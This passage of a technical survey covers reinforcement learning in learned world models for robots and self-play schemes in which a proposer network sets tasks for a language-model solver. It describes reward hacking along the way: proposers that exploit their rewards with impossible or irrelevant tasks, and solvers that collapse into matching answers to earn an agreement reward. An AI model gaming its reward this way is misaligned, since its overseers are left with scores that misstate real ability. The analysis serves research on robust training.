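
To check the scorer, people labelled 50 clips as hallucinated or sound. Given one clip of each kind, the scorer rates the hallucinated one as more doubtful about 94% of the time. A measure based only on image quality does so 31% of the time, worse than guessing, so good-looking video is a poor sign that the model is right.

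The effect on the policies was mixed. The table gives success rates on three groups of LIBERO tasks after 200 training steps with α = 0.3.

| Tasks | Without the scorer | With the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 64.0% | 61.6% |

The gain on the spatial tasks was large throughout training. On the object tasks, the version without the scorer did better at 120 steps. On the goal tasks, a stronger discount of α = 1 raised success to 66.2%, but choosing the discount by its score on the test tasks biases the result in the method's favour. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers tuned α for each group of tasks, although the figures in the table match a single setting.

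The version without the scorer is essentially WoVR with no refresh of the world model. Chen and colleagues left the refresh out of every method they compared, arguing that it would help them all equally. They did not test this, and the scorer may well help less when the world model is already up to date.

On a real humanoid robot, the policy succeeded in 27 of 40 trials before reinforcement learning, 29 after training with the reduced version of WoVR, and 32 after training with HaWMPO. The three-trial difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

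The discount has no effect when it reduces every reward in a group by the same proportion, because the policy learns by comparing attempts within the group. It can weaken false successes, but it can't correct false failures, where the model wrongly assigned a reward of zero, because multiplying zero by the discount still gives zero.

### Practising every stage of a long task

In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended WoVR to robots with three cameras and to longer tasks. They trained one policy for six real tasks, such as pressing a button, stacking cups and folding a towel. The world model learned from 120 real episodes per task, and the policy then practised only in the model. Average success rose from 39.2% after supervised training to 55.8%, or 20 more successes in 120 trials.

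One change in WoVR+ is to apply the same random shift to a whole sequence of planned movements, which keeps the arm's motion smooth. A policy has to vary its movements to discover better ones, but separate random noise in every movement makes the arm jitter. The model predicts the results of jitter badly because the recordings contain little of it.

The researchers compared the two kinds of noise on two simulated tasks, and also compared imagined practice with practice in the actual simulator. The table gives success rates from random starting positions.

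| Training | Adjusting a bottle | Clicking a bell |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 70.7% | 72.7% |
| World model, separate noise | 74.2% | 86.3% |
| World model, shared noise | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| Actual simulator, same limited number of episodes | 68.8% | 79.3% |
| Actual simulator, as many episodes as needed | 94.5% | 98.8% |

With smooth exploration, imagined practice worked almost as well as unlimited practice in the simulator. Both versions used the same world model, so the large difference on the bottle task came from how the policy explored.

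The hardest real task was packing a phone, which takes about 70 seconds. The robot has to move the base of a box into position, put the phone in, turn the lid and pass it to the other gripper, and close the box. Full-length rollouts work badly for this task because few of them reach the last stage, and those that do contain many generated frames. Zhou and colleagues compared the model's predictions with real attempts and found that full-length rollouts increasingly overestimated success in the later stages. Predictions that started from a real recording at the beginning of each stage were much closer to the real results.

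WoVR+ starts its rollouts at the beginning of a stage and rewards the policy for completing that stage. The researchers compared this with several alternatives and tested each policy on the whole task 20 times.

| Training | Closed the box, of the attempts that got that far | Completed the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 6 of 7 | 30% |
| Full-length rollouts, one reward at the end | 10 of 11 | 50% |
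| Full-length rollouts, a reward for each stage | 11 of 16 | 55% |
| Rollouts from a single key moment, as in WoVR | 10 of 10 | 50% |
| Rollouts from each stage, mostly the early ones | 4 of 18 | 20% |
| Rollouts from each stage, all equally often | 15 of 16 | 75% |

The last two rows show that short rollouts were not enough by themselves. The two versions had the same world model, starting states and rewards, and differed only in how often the policy practised each stage. In the less successful version, the policy practised each stage about as often as full-length rollouts reach it, so it rarely practised closing the box. It became worse at this than it had been before reinforcement learning, perhaps because practice on the other stages changed weights that closing the box relied on.

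The improvement from 30% to 75% is harder to attribute to chance than the other differences. With full-length rollouts, adding rewards for each stage raised the number of successes from 10 to 11, and the best version succeeded 4 more times than that in 20 trials.

Practising by stages also requires people to divide the task into stages and mark where each one begins in the recordings. The recordings have to include every stage. If the robot has never got as far as picking up the lid, they contain no real moment from which it can practise closing the box.

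## Networks that set tasks for a solver

The people who trained the phone-packing robot had to divide the job into stages and decide how often the robot should practise each one. A second network, called the proposer, can make such decisions for the learner, called the solver. A proposer might pick a place for a robot to reach, build a maze or write a mathematics problem, and it adjusts its tasks as the solver improves.

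### Why tasks of middling difficulty teach most

Suppose a solver earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and answers correctly with probability p. The variance of its reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

This variance matters because language models usually learn such tasks by comparing several attempts at each one. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

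If the solver's probability of success, p, is 0.05, a group of 20 attempts typically contains one success, with an advantage of 0.95, and 19 failures, each with an advantage of −0.05. If p is 0.95, the group typically contains one failure, with an advantage of −0.95, and 19 successes, each with an advantage of 0.05. If p is 0.5, every attempt has an advantage of about 0.5 or −0.5, so they all affect the solver substantially. If every attempt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the solver learns nothing from the group.

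| Success rate p | Variance p(1 − p) | Chance that 8 attempts all get the same reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 66% |

Larger groups waste fewer tasks. With 32 attempts, the chance that they all fail at p = 0.05 drops to 19%. But a larger group doesn't help when p is exactly 0 or 1, and Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) prove in *LILO* that most existing methods learn nothing from such questions. Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by their standard deviation, which increases the advantage of a rare success but doesn't help when every attempt in the group gets the same reward.

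The solver's improvement follows the same pattern in a simple model where a single number θ represents its skill and its success rate is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), so raising θ by 0.1 raises a success rate of 50% to 52.5%, but 5% only to 5.5% and 95% only to 95.5%. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) cites a more general proof that the variance of the rewards sets a lower bound on the expected improvement from a task.

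A task with a middling success rate is not always worth learning. If a question has two reasonable readings, half of the solver's attempts may follow the reading that matches the answer key. The results then have the highest possible variance, but training on the question mostly teaches the solver which reading the proposer happened to use. A proposer that seeks out such questions is like a curiosity-driven agent that keeps watching static on a television because it can't predict what comes next.

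### Rewards for the proposer

The simplest scheme rewards the proposer whenever the solver fails. A proposer that builds mazes can then get the maximum reward by walling off the exit, and the solver learns nothing.

Asymmetric self-play, which Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes the proposer do the task first. One agent, Alice, acts for a while and stops. Another agent, Bob, then has to undo what Alice did or, in a second version, repeat it from the same starting point. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, Alice's reward is

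c × max(0, t_B − t_A)

and Bob's is −c × t_B, where c is a constant. If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob takes 20, Alice earns 15c. Once Bob also needs only 5, Alice earns nothing for that task and has to find another. Because Alice's own steps reduce the reward, the best tasks for Alice are the simplest ones that Bob cannot yet do.

Alice can still exploit actions that can't be undone. If Alice knocks a vase off a table and Bob has to restore it, Bob runs out of time, and Alice can earn a high reward in every episode by repeating this. The version in which Bob undoes Alice's actions therefore suits only environments where nearly everything is reversible.

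PAIRED, a 2020 method by Michael Dennis and colleagues, deals with impossible tasks by adding a second solver. The proposer's reward is regret, which PAIRED estimates as the second solver's score minus the first solver's. The second solver is also rewarded for a large gap, so it learns to score well.

| Maze | Reward for the first solver's failure | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No route to the exit | 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
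| Exit next to the start | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Long route that only the second solver finds | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Regret also has weaknesses. The proposer gets no reward for a maze that is solvable but too hard for both solvers, even if it would soon be useful. Luck can inflate measured regret too. Suppose the exit is behind one of two doors at random, so each solver succeeds half the time. If regret is measured as the second solver's best score in four attempts minus the first solver's average, its expected value is 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44, although the solvers are equally good.

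The most direct reward for the proposer is the solver's measured improvement. The system tests the solver, trains it on the proposed tasks and tests it again. Impossible, trivial and ambiguous tasks should give a reward near zero. A proposer could still exploit a narrow test, for example by teaching the solver that most answers are small whole numbers. The method also takes a lot of compute, because every reward requires a training run.

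### Tasks that a program can answer

A language model can propose tasks in words or code, so it has a far wider range of tasks to choose from than a network that designs mazes. *LongZero* (2026) describes how the approach has spread from code and mathematics to games and agents and applies it to reasoning over long texts.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a single language model in both roles, while the programming language Python supplies the answers. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might sort a list and drop the largest number, which turns 4, 1, 3 into 1, 3. There are three kinds of task:

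- **Deduction:** find the output from the program and the input.
- **Abduction:** find an input that makes the program produce a given output.
- **Induction:** write the program from examples of its inputs and outputs.

As the proposer, the model receives some of its earlier tasks and writes a different one. Python runs the program in the new task, and the task is discarded if the program fails. Otherwise, the model attempts the task several times, Python checks each attempt, and training updates the model in both roles.

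The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, except that it is 0 if they all fail. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the reward is 0.875, and if four do, it is 0.5. Zhao and colleagues say that this favours moderate difficulty, although the formula pays most for the hardest task with at least one success. Very hard tasks are still a poor bet for the proposer because all the attempts usually fail. With eight attempts, the expected reward is

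1 − p − (1 − p)⁸

which is highest at a success rate of about 26%. With 32 attempts, the peak moves to about 11%, so a more careful measurement also makes the proposer's tasks harder.

Although the training tasks were all about code, the average mathematics score rose by 10.9 points for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and by 15.2 points for its coding version. Zhao and colleagues report an average over code and mathematics 1.8 points above that of the best model trained by reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of human-selected questions. Larger models gained more: coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved overall by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. "Zero data" refers only to this stage of training, since the models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code.

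Even a pointless program gives the solver a correct example, because running it in Python shows what it does. But this checks only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. A version based on Llama 3.1 8B occasionally wrote worrying reasoning, which the researchers took as a sign that more safety work was needed.

### Keeping the tasks useful in long runs

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, argue that methods such as Absolute Zero stop improving in long runs because the proposer learns to exploit a reward based only on the solver's success rate. They tested this on 3,323 mathematical theorems written for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Three copies of a 7-billion-weight model fill the roles of conjecturer (the proposer), solver and guide:

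1. The conjecturer receives a theorem that the solver has not yet proved and writes a simpler, related one.
2. The solver makes eight attempts to prove each theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The guide scores the new theorem for its relevance to the original and for clarity.
4. The conjecturer's reward is (1 − s) × the guide's score, with s again the share of successful attempts.

If two of eight proofs succeed and the guide's score is 0.5 out of 1, the conjecturer's reward is (1 − 2/8) × 0.5 = 0.375. The reward is zero for theorems the solver never proves and for the easiest 30% in each batch. The guide affects only which theorems the conjecturer learns to write, so a mistake by the guide cannot make Lean accept a false proof.

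The fairest baseline is the same model trained by reinforcement learning directly on the target theorems. The researchers tuned three versions of this baseline and used the best. Self-play's estimated ceiling was 7% higher than the baseline's, and self-play passed the baseline's estimated ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. The baseline never proved 1,346 of the theorems, and self-play proved almost a tenth of these.

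After 6.3 million attempts, the system had proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion weights proved in four attempts at each. The comparison reflects repeated training as well as ability, because the smaller model had trained on these same theorems throughout. The curve fitted to the full system's results levels off at 67.1% of the theorems.

Without the guide, the conjecturer produced far more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove, but the solver proved fewer of the targets. Over 80% of the new theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with under 10% of the targets, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The solver can prove such theorems at a suitable rate even if they don't help it prove the original theorem.

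Removing the guide lowered the estimated ceiling by only 1.6 points, from 67.1% to 65.5%. The researchers treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, so the guide's benefit is real but modest. A frozen conjecturer did worse than either version, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the conjecturer wrote. The largest loss came from removing the guide and also no longer giving the conjecturer the unsolved theorems, which left self-play no better than the baseline.

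The solver's training method also affects the proposer. When the solver was trained with CISPO, a method similar to GRPO, its answers became almost identical from one attempt to the next. Most theorems then had a success rate of either 0 or 1, so the proposer earned almost no reward and stopped learning. The successful version trained the solver only on correct proofs of theorems with a success rate of at most one half, which kept its attempts varied.

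The guide also relied on input from people and another model. The researchers read generated theorems from a long trial run and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. They trained the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini so that it would write its scores in a usable format.

### Answers by majority vote

Python and Lean cannot answer an ordinary mathematics question written in English. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use the solver's own most common answer instead. Two copies of a language model, the challenger (the proposer) and the solver, take turns to learn:

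1. The challenger writes questions, and the frozen solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label.
2. The challenger trains to write questions on which about half of the answers match the label.
3. The improved challenger writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those with three to seven matching answers out of ten.
4. The solver trains on these questions and earns a reward for giving the label.

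If p̂ is the share of answers that match the label, the challenger's reward is

1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for writing many similar questions. Five matches out of ten earn 1, three or seven earn 0.6, and nine earn 0.2.

p̂ measures agreement among the solver's answers instead of correctness, so the formula only resembles a reward for middling difficulty. Suppose five answers to a question are 12, the rest are scattered, and the true answer is 14. The challenger earns the full reward, the question passes the filter, and the solver learns to answer 12. An ambiguous question can also earn the full reward.

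Huang and colleagues measured how often the labels were wrong by sampling 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treating GPT-4o's answers as correct.

| Round | Correct labels | Correct answers from the solver of round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 59% |
| 2 | 69% | 53% |
| 3 | 63% | 47% |

The last column uses the same solver each time, so its decline shows the questions became harder. The labels also became less reliable, because a majority vote is least reliable on questions the solver finds hard. By the third round, more than a third of the labels were wrong.

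The fairest baseline here is the same procedure with an untrained challenger. Compared with this baseline, training the challenger raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.0 to 49.9, but Qwen3-8B-Base's only from 52.1 to 53.7. Two models from another family gained 1.5 and 1.8 points. Much of the improvement over the original models therefore comes from practice on generated questions and does not depend on training the challenger.

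In a longer test, the 4-billion-weight model's score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. A 0.6-billion-weight model was already past its peak after the first round. Larger models took longer to decline, but every size tested eventually did.

R-Zero may be more useful as preparation for training on human-labelled questions. Training the 4-billion-weight model on those questions alone gave a score of 49.0, about the same as R-Zero alone. Using R-Zero first raised the score to 51.3. For the 8-billion-weight model, the score was 53.2 with human-labelled questions alone and 56.8 with R-Zero first. The combined method also involved more training, so its advantage does not come only from better questions.

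### Rewarding progress on real problems

A proposer that writes its own answers can still learn from a reliable signal if its reward depends on the solver's results on other problems. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested this with a system called SOAR in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*. They started with competition problems that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had failed on all 128 attempts, which left ordinary reinforcement learning with almost no signal to learn from.

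A teacher copy of the model writes 256 questions with answers and divides them into four sets. Four student copies then train on each set for ten short updates. The set's reward is the students' average gain on a sample of 64 hard problems with known answers:

accuracy after training − accuracy before training

The teacher never receives the hard problems. After each test the student returns to its earlier state, unless the teacher's average reward over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, in which case an improved student becomes the new starting point. The teacher's questions must then improve that student further.

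One more correct answer out of 64 raises a student's accuracy by 1.6 points, so a single test is very noisy. The one-point threshold is smaller than that, but it applies to the average of 48 student runs.

To evaluate the result, the researchers trained new students on the hard problems and 128 extra questions. The table gives the share of unseen hard problems that a student solved at least once in 32 attempts.

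| Training | MATH problems | HARP problems |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems alone | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Hard problems alone, four times as many attempts | 12.4% | – |
| With questions from a teacher rewarded for difficulty | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| With questions from SOAR's teacher | 19.1% | 11.2% |
| With real questions from the MATH collection | 21.8% | 11.9% |

The fairest baseline is the teacher rewarded for difficulty, because it wrote the same number of questions as SOAR's teacher. Its reward formula was almost the same as Absolute Zero's. SOAR's teacher did better by 5 points on MATH and 1.6 on HARP, but results varied widely between runs, partly because one of the three difficulty-rewarded teachers wrote questions that hardly helped. Students trained on SOAR's questions still solved only 1.6% of the MATH problems on a single attempt.

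Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked only 36.5% of SOAR's answers as correct, compared with 55.5% for the difficulty-rewarded teacher, although it marked 70% of SOAR's questions as solvable as written. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a clear, relevant question matters more than a correct answer for a model that is stuck. This probably depends on the reward, because if a set's wrong answers hurt the students, their scores on real problems would fall and the teacher would learn not to write similar sets. The new students also trained on the hard problems, with their true answers.

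The amount of computation SOAR needs is a serious drawback. One run occupied 32 graphics processors for at least two days, while training a new student took about 12 hours on eight. Even the baseline with four times as many attempts probably used only about a quarter of SOAR's computation, so the comparison does not show whether using the same amount of computation directly on the hard problems would work as well.

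In SOAR, the teacher's reward fell each time a better student became the starting point, then recovered as the teacher found new questions. No run had more than four of these promotions. The researchers stopped at 200 rounds because of the cost. In their initial runs, the teacher's rewards had levelled off by about round 200 on MATH and round 170 on HARP.

### Estimating progress without a test

*INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a question's benefit without training and testing extra students. Its generator reads a passage from a science textbook and writes a question with a reference answer. Nothing checks the answer, so it may be wrong even though the generator has read the passage.

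The reward uses the solver's gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to change each weight. Let g be the direction that would improve the solver's answers to 800 real science questions, and let d be the direction in which one generated question would move the weights. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

(g · d) / (|g| |d|)

Suppose the solver has only two weights and g = (1, 0). A generated question with d = (3, 4) gets a reward of 3/5 = 0.6, because it moves the solver partly in the right direction. A question with d = (0, 1) gets 0, and one with d = (−1, 0) gets −1. A wrong reference answer changes d, which can lower the reward if the change would lead the solver away from good answers to the real questions. But the estimate covers only one small update and depends on how well the 800 questions represent the wider subject.

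The researchers compared the full method with three simpler ways to train Qwen3-8B-Base. The table gives the gain over the untrained model in points.

| What the solver trained on | Mathematics and physics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The 800 real questions | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Questions from a frozen generator of the same size | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Questions from a frozen generator with 32 billion weights | 3.3 | 7.5 |
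| Questions from the trained generator | 7.2 | about 7.2 |

Each row comes from a single run. In three separate runs of the full method, the mathematics and physics score had a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The advantage over the frozen generators is therefore fairly convincing in mathematics, but the one-point advantage over the real questions could be due to chance.

The solver that trained directly on the 800 real questions also largely memorised them, scoring 86.5% on those questions but only 38.4% on 9,038 others from the same source. The solver that trained on generated questions scored 41.9% on the 800 and 39.2% on the others.

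The smaller Qwen3-4B-Base gained almost nothing from the trained generator, averaging 33.5 overall compared with 33.2 with a frozen one. When the researchers used only 100 or 200 real questions to calculate the reward, the model did worse than with the frozen generator. A direction estimated from so few questions can be inaccurate and misdirect the generator's training.

The generator's reward fell close to zero within about 20 rounds of training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the solver, which learns from each useful question and then needs a different one. The generator's reward rose when they froze the solver, which supports this explanation. The questions also changed more slowly later in training. On the generator's questions, GPT-5.4 initially scored 5 points higher than the untrained solver. The gap grew to 11.9 points by round 30 but only to 13.6 by round 90. This suggests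 that the curriculum was levelling off, though it does not show whether the solver had stopped improving.

Rankings of the methods depend on who runs the tests. On Qwen3-4B-Base, Huang and colleagues found that R-Zero beat Absolute Zero in mathematics by 3.5 points. Chen and colleagues used a different set of mathematics and physics benchmarks and found Absolute Zero ahead by 1.4 points. It also scored slightly higher than their own method. Differences of a few points are therefore weak evidence that one proposer is better than another.

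### When a third network judges the answers

Tasks such as writing a poem or giving advice have no answer that a program could check or a majority vote could determine. For such tasks, J-Zero uses a judge, a network that scores each answer between 0 and 1. The solver's reward is this score, and the challenger's reward is 1 minus the solver's average score, with a penalty for repetition.

J-Zero again rewards the task-setting network when the solver fails, so an impossible task can earn the highest reward. To limit the damage, it trains the solver only on the tasks with the widest spread of scores. This extends the idea of reward variance to scores other than 0 and 1. If two tasks both average 0.2, but one scores 0.2 every time and the other ranges from 0 to 0.8, only the second is likely to be used for training.

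A fixed judge eventually cannot distinguish the solver's good answers from its better ones, so J-Zero trains the judge as well. Training the judge on its own scores would reinforce its mistakes, so Chu and colleagues instead use pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. The judge learns to prefer the solver's answer to the challenger's, because only the solver is trained to answer well. It also learns to prefer an answer assembled from solved subtasks to one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

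These assumptions were not always right. In an independent comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's 88% of the time in the first round and about 66% later. It preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth, but this rose to between 70% and 80% in later rounds as the solver got better at the subtasks. Many of the judge's early training examples therefore labeled the worse answer as the better one.

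The fairest baseline is the same system with a frozen judge. With Qwen3-4B-Base, training the judge raised the average score from 52.7 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers, and from 16.4 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. The frozen-judge version levelled off after about three rounds, while the full system was still improving when the experiment ended after ten. In the same tests, R-Zero peaked after two rounds.

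Part of this success comes from outside the loop, because the judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-weight network already trained on a large collection of human and AI preferences. Other language models also score the open-ended benchmarks, so some of the gain there may reflect scoring preferences that the judge and those models have in common.

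## Collapse and bias when the system supplies its own answers

Unlike J-Zero, R-Zero has no judge trained outside the loop. Its solver gets an agreement reward for matching the majority answer among its own attempts, even when that answer is wrong. Training on such a reward can eventually destroy abilities the solver already had.

### How agreement amplifies a mistake

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 14. The solver answers 12 in 40% of its attempts and 14 in 30%, and the rest are scattered. If each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer, whether or not that answer is right, then after five rounds the solver answers 12 about 96% of the time and 14 about 2% of the time.

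He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that an idealised version of this training ends with the solver always giving its initial majority answer. They also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. *Co-RL* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a choice between two answers. It shows that an exact 50–50 split is unstable, because any slight preference for one answer grows.

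Agreement rewards still work well at first, because models tend to be more consistent when they are right. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on about 17,000 competition problems without their answers. The model's accuracy on other tests initially rose about as fast as it did in training with the true answers, to roughly twice the starting level. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the agreement reward suddenly rose. By then the model was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question.

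*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model that correctly worked out that a solution in a chemistry problem needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. The model also found the right formula for a problem about a turning wheel, but again answered 0. It earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. Better settings seem only to delay the decline. When He and colleagues tuned the settings for five rewards based on agreement or confidence, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings.

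### Why one answer spreads to every question

Amplification explains why a solver becomes certain of a wrong answer to one question, but not why it gives the same answer to every question. The number of training problems affects this. In experiments by He and colleagues, training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more the solver consistently learned to exploit the reward.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains this with a simple model in which every question has two possible answers. The solver's preference on each question is the sum of a part specific to that question and a part shared by all questions, such as a general tendency to answer 0. With N questions, each specific part receives only 1/N of the training, but the shared part receives a contribution from every question. If there are few questions, the solver soon settles on an answer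 to each, and a small shared bias can no longer change those answers. If there are many, settling takes longer, which gives the shared bias time to grow.

In this model, collapse sets in above roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

problems. Here δ is the size of the initial shared bias, λ is how strongly the shared part affects each question, and G is larger when the solver starts out less certain. With δ = 0.01, λ = 0.1 and a solver that initially favours one answer by 62% to 38%, the limit is about 900 problems. Doubling λ lowers it to about 220.

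Ding also trained a small language model with an agreement reward. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse entirely, and putting it back caused collapse again. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory's predictions for individual runs were right no more often than always predicting collapse would have been.

Whether errors are shared may also explain why majority votes can work despite many wrong labels. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that the effect of wrong labels depends on whether the errors across a batch of problems have a component in common. Errors that push the solver in unrelated directions would largely cancel out.

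Some remedies try to preserve a variety of answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculate how large a bonus for rare answers must be to prevent collapse. With G attempts per question, its weight must exceed 1/log(G − 1), or about 0.37 for 16 attempts, if the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If it is added afterwards, the weight must be two to three times larger. In their test on mathematics problems, the bonus prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the attempts, but it lowered accuracy on a single attempt. They also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike leaves their ranking unchanged, so it cannot correct a wrong majority.

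*Co-rewarding* (2025) offers another remedy, which compares answers to differently worded versions of a question. On three Qwen models, the accuracy of the votes stayed stable, while the accuracy of plain majority voting declined sharply. But a misconception that leads to the same wrong answer despite the rewording would still earn a reward. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, agreement gives no independent guarantee that an answer is correct.

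### A gate on the questions

Most of these remedies change the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, argue that it matters more which tasks the solver trains on. They tested a data gate, a filter that decides which generated tasks may enter the training data. As in Absolute Zero, a single language model acts as both proposer and solver, and the solver has to predict what a Python program prints. Training has four steps:

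1. The proposer writes a program and an input, along with the output it expects.
2. Python runs the program twice.
3. The gate admits the task if the program runs successfully and gives the same output both times. With the gate off, every task in a readable format gets in.
4. The solver makes 16 attempts at each task it trains on, and training updates the model in both roles.

The solver's reward had two versions. The grounded reward was 1 for matching Python's output and 0 otherwise. The agreement reward for an answer was the share of the 16 attempts that gave that answer, so an answer that appeared 12 times earned 0.75 whether or not it was right.

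The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate. The grounded version measured success against Python's output, and the ungrounded version measured it against the proposer's own expected output.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language with 15 operations on whole numbers. Every valid expression in it has exactly one result, and the model had never seen the language. The model started at about 14% accuracy on Python and 53% on the artificial language. The table gives its accuracy after training.

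| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71% | 61% |
| On | Grounded | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Ungrounded | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Grounded | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Ungrounded | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

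On Python, all three versions with the gate learned well, and all four without it collapsed. The third row is the most surprising because its solver did almost as well as the one graded by Python, even though neither reward used Python's output. Python only confirmed that each question had a definite answer.

### Why ungated tasks do so much damage

A Python program that prints a set of three words may list them in a different order each time it runs, so there is no single right output to learn. If all 16 attempts to predict the output list the words alphabetically, they still get the full agreement reward. A difficult program with a definite output offers more to learn, but attempts at it are more likely to differ and so get a lower reward.

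Pu and colleagues found that bad tasks received more reward than good ones once the solver had settled on a false consensus. Within about 200 steps, the solver's answers agreed almost perfectly and were almost all wrong.

Grounded rewards failed on Python for a different reason. In some tasks, Python printed three words in an arbitrary one of six possible orders, and the solver could match that order only by guessing. As these tasks filled the training data, the reward became uninformative. This explains why the solver stopped learning, but only partly explains why it lost the ability it started with.

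In the artificial language, where tasks cannot be ambiguous, solvers with a grounded reward stayed near their starting level even without the gate. The paper's claim that no reward is enough without a gate therefore applies only where tasks can be ambiguous. The test had 150 questions, so chance could easily move a score by 8 points in either direction. The improvements with the gate are only suggestive, but the falls to 38% and 18% are too large to dismiss as chance.

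A gate like this may not always be enough either. The competition problems in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment had definite answers, but their solver still collapsed after about as many steps as in Pu and colleagues' runs. Checking both the questions and the answers wherever possible is probably safest. *CompassPlay* (2026) does this by using Python or Lean to judge each attempt. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) extends the approach to long tasks in software environments, training its solver only on accepted tasks and checking success from the state of the environment.

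### A better-informed proposer and a leaking gate

On Python, with the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the solver collapsed sooner with a grounded proposer, which has access to the true outputs, than with one that relied on its own guesses. The true outputs gave no protection because the solver's reward never used them. Pu and colleagues suggest that the grounded proposer wrote cleaner, more clearly structured programs, on which the solver's attempts converged faster.

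This explanation is uncertain. It fits poorly with the finding that ambiguous tasks are the easiest to agree on. Also, in the artificial language, the solver with the grounded proposer ended with higher accuracy, 38% against 18%. With the gate on, the same combination of rewards reached 67% on Python.

Real filters also make mistakes, so the researchers let a fixed share of the bad tasks through. Neither reward was grounded in these runs. With a leak of 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while its accuracy on the Python test fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% with a leak of 20%, but dropped to 0.4% at 40%. The problem could therefore first be detected only by comparing the reward with correct answers during training.

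The collapse took even longer to show up in a broader set of tests. At a leak of 40%, the average score across several kinds of task was still slightly above its starting level.

In another run, the gate was strict for the first 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy kept up with the fully gated run until step 400, but by step 500 it was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for the fully gated run. A leak of the same size from the start had done almost no harm to test accuracy, so results probably vary considerably between runs, and it is hard to call even a small leak safe on this evidence.

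### When the questions all become alike

The system eventually stopped improving despite its strict gate, which shows that a proposer can run out of useful questions even when every answer is correct. Learning slowed after about 160 steps as the proposer contributed fewer new tasks, and it stopped around step 440, when the solver had little left to learn from the stored tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the training data.

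Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, followed this loss of variety through five rounds of R-Zero. Nearly all of it happened between the first and second rounds. They measured variety in several ways:

- **Self-BLEU** measures how much wording the questions share.
- **The Vendi score** estimates how many distinct kinds of question there are, based on similarity of meaning. If 100 questions consist of four unrelated questions copied 25 times each, the score is 4.
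- **Epiplexity**, Finzi and colleagues' measure, estimates how much learnable structure the questions contain.

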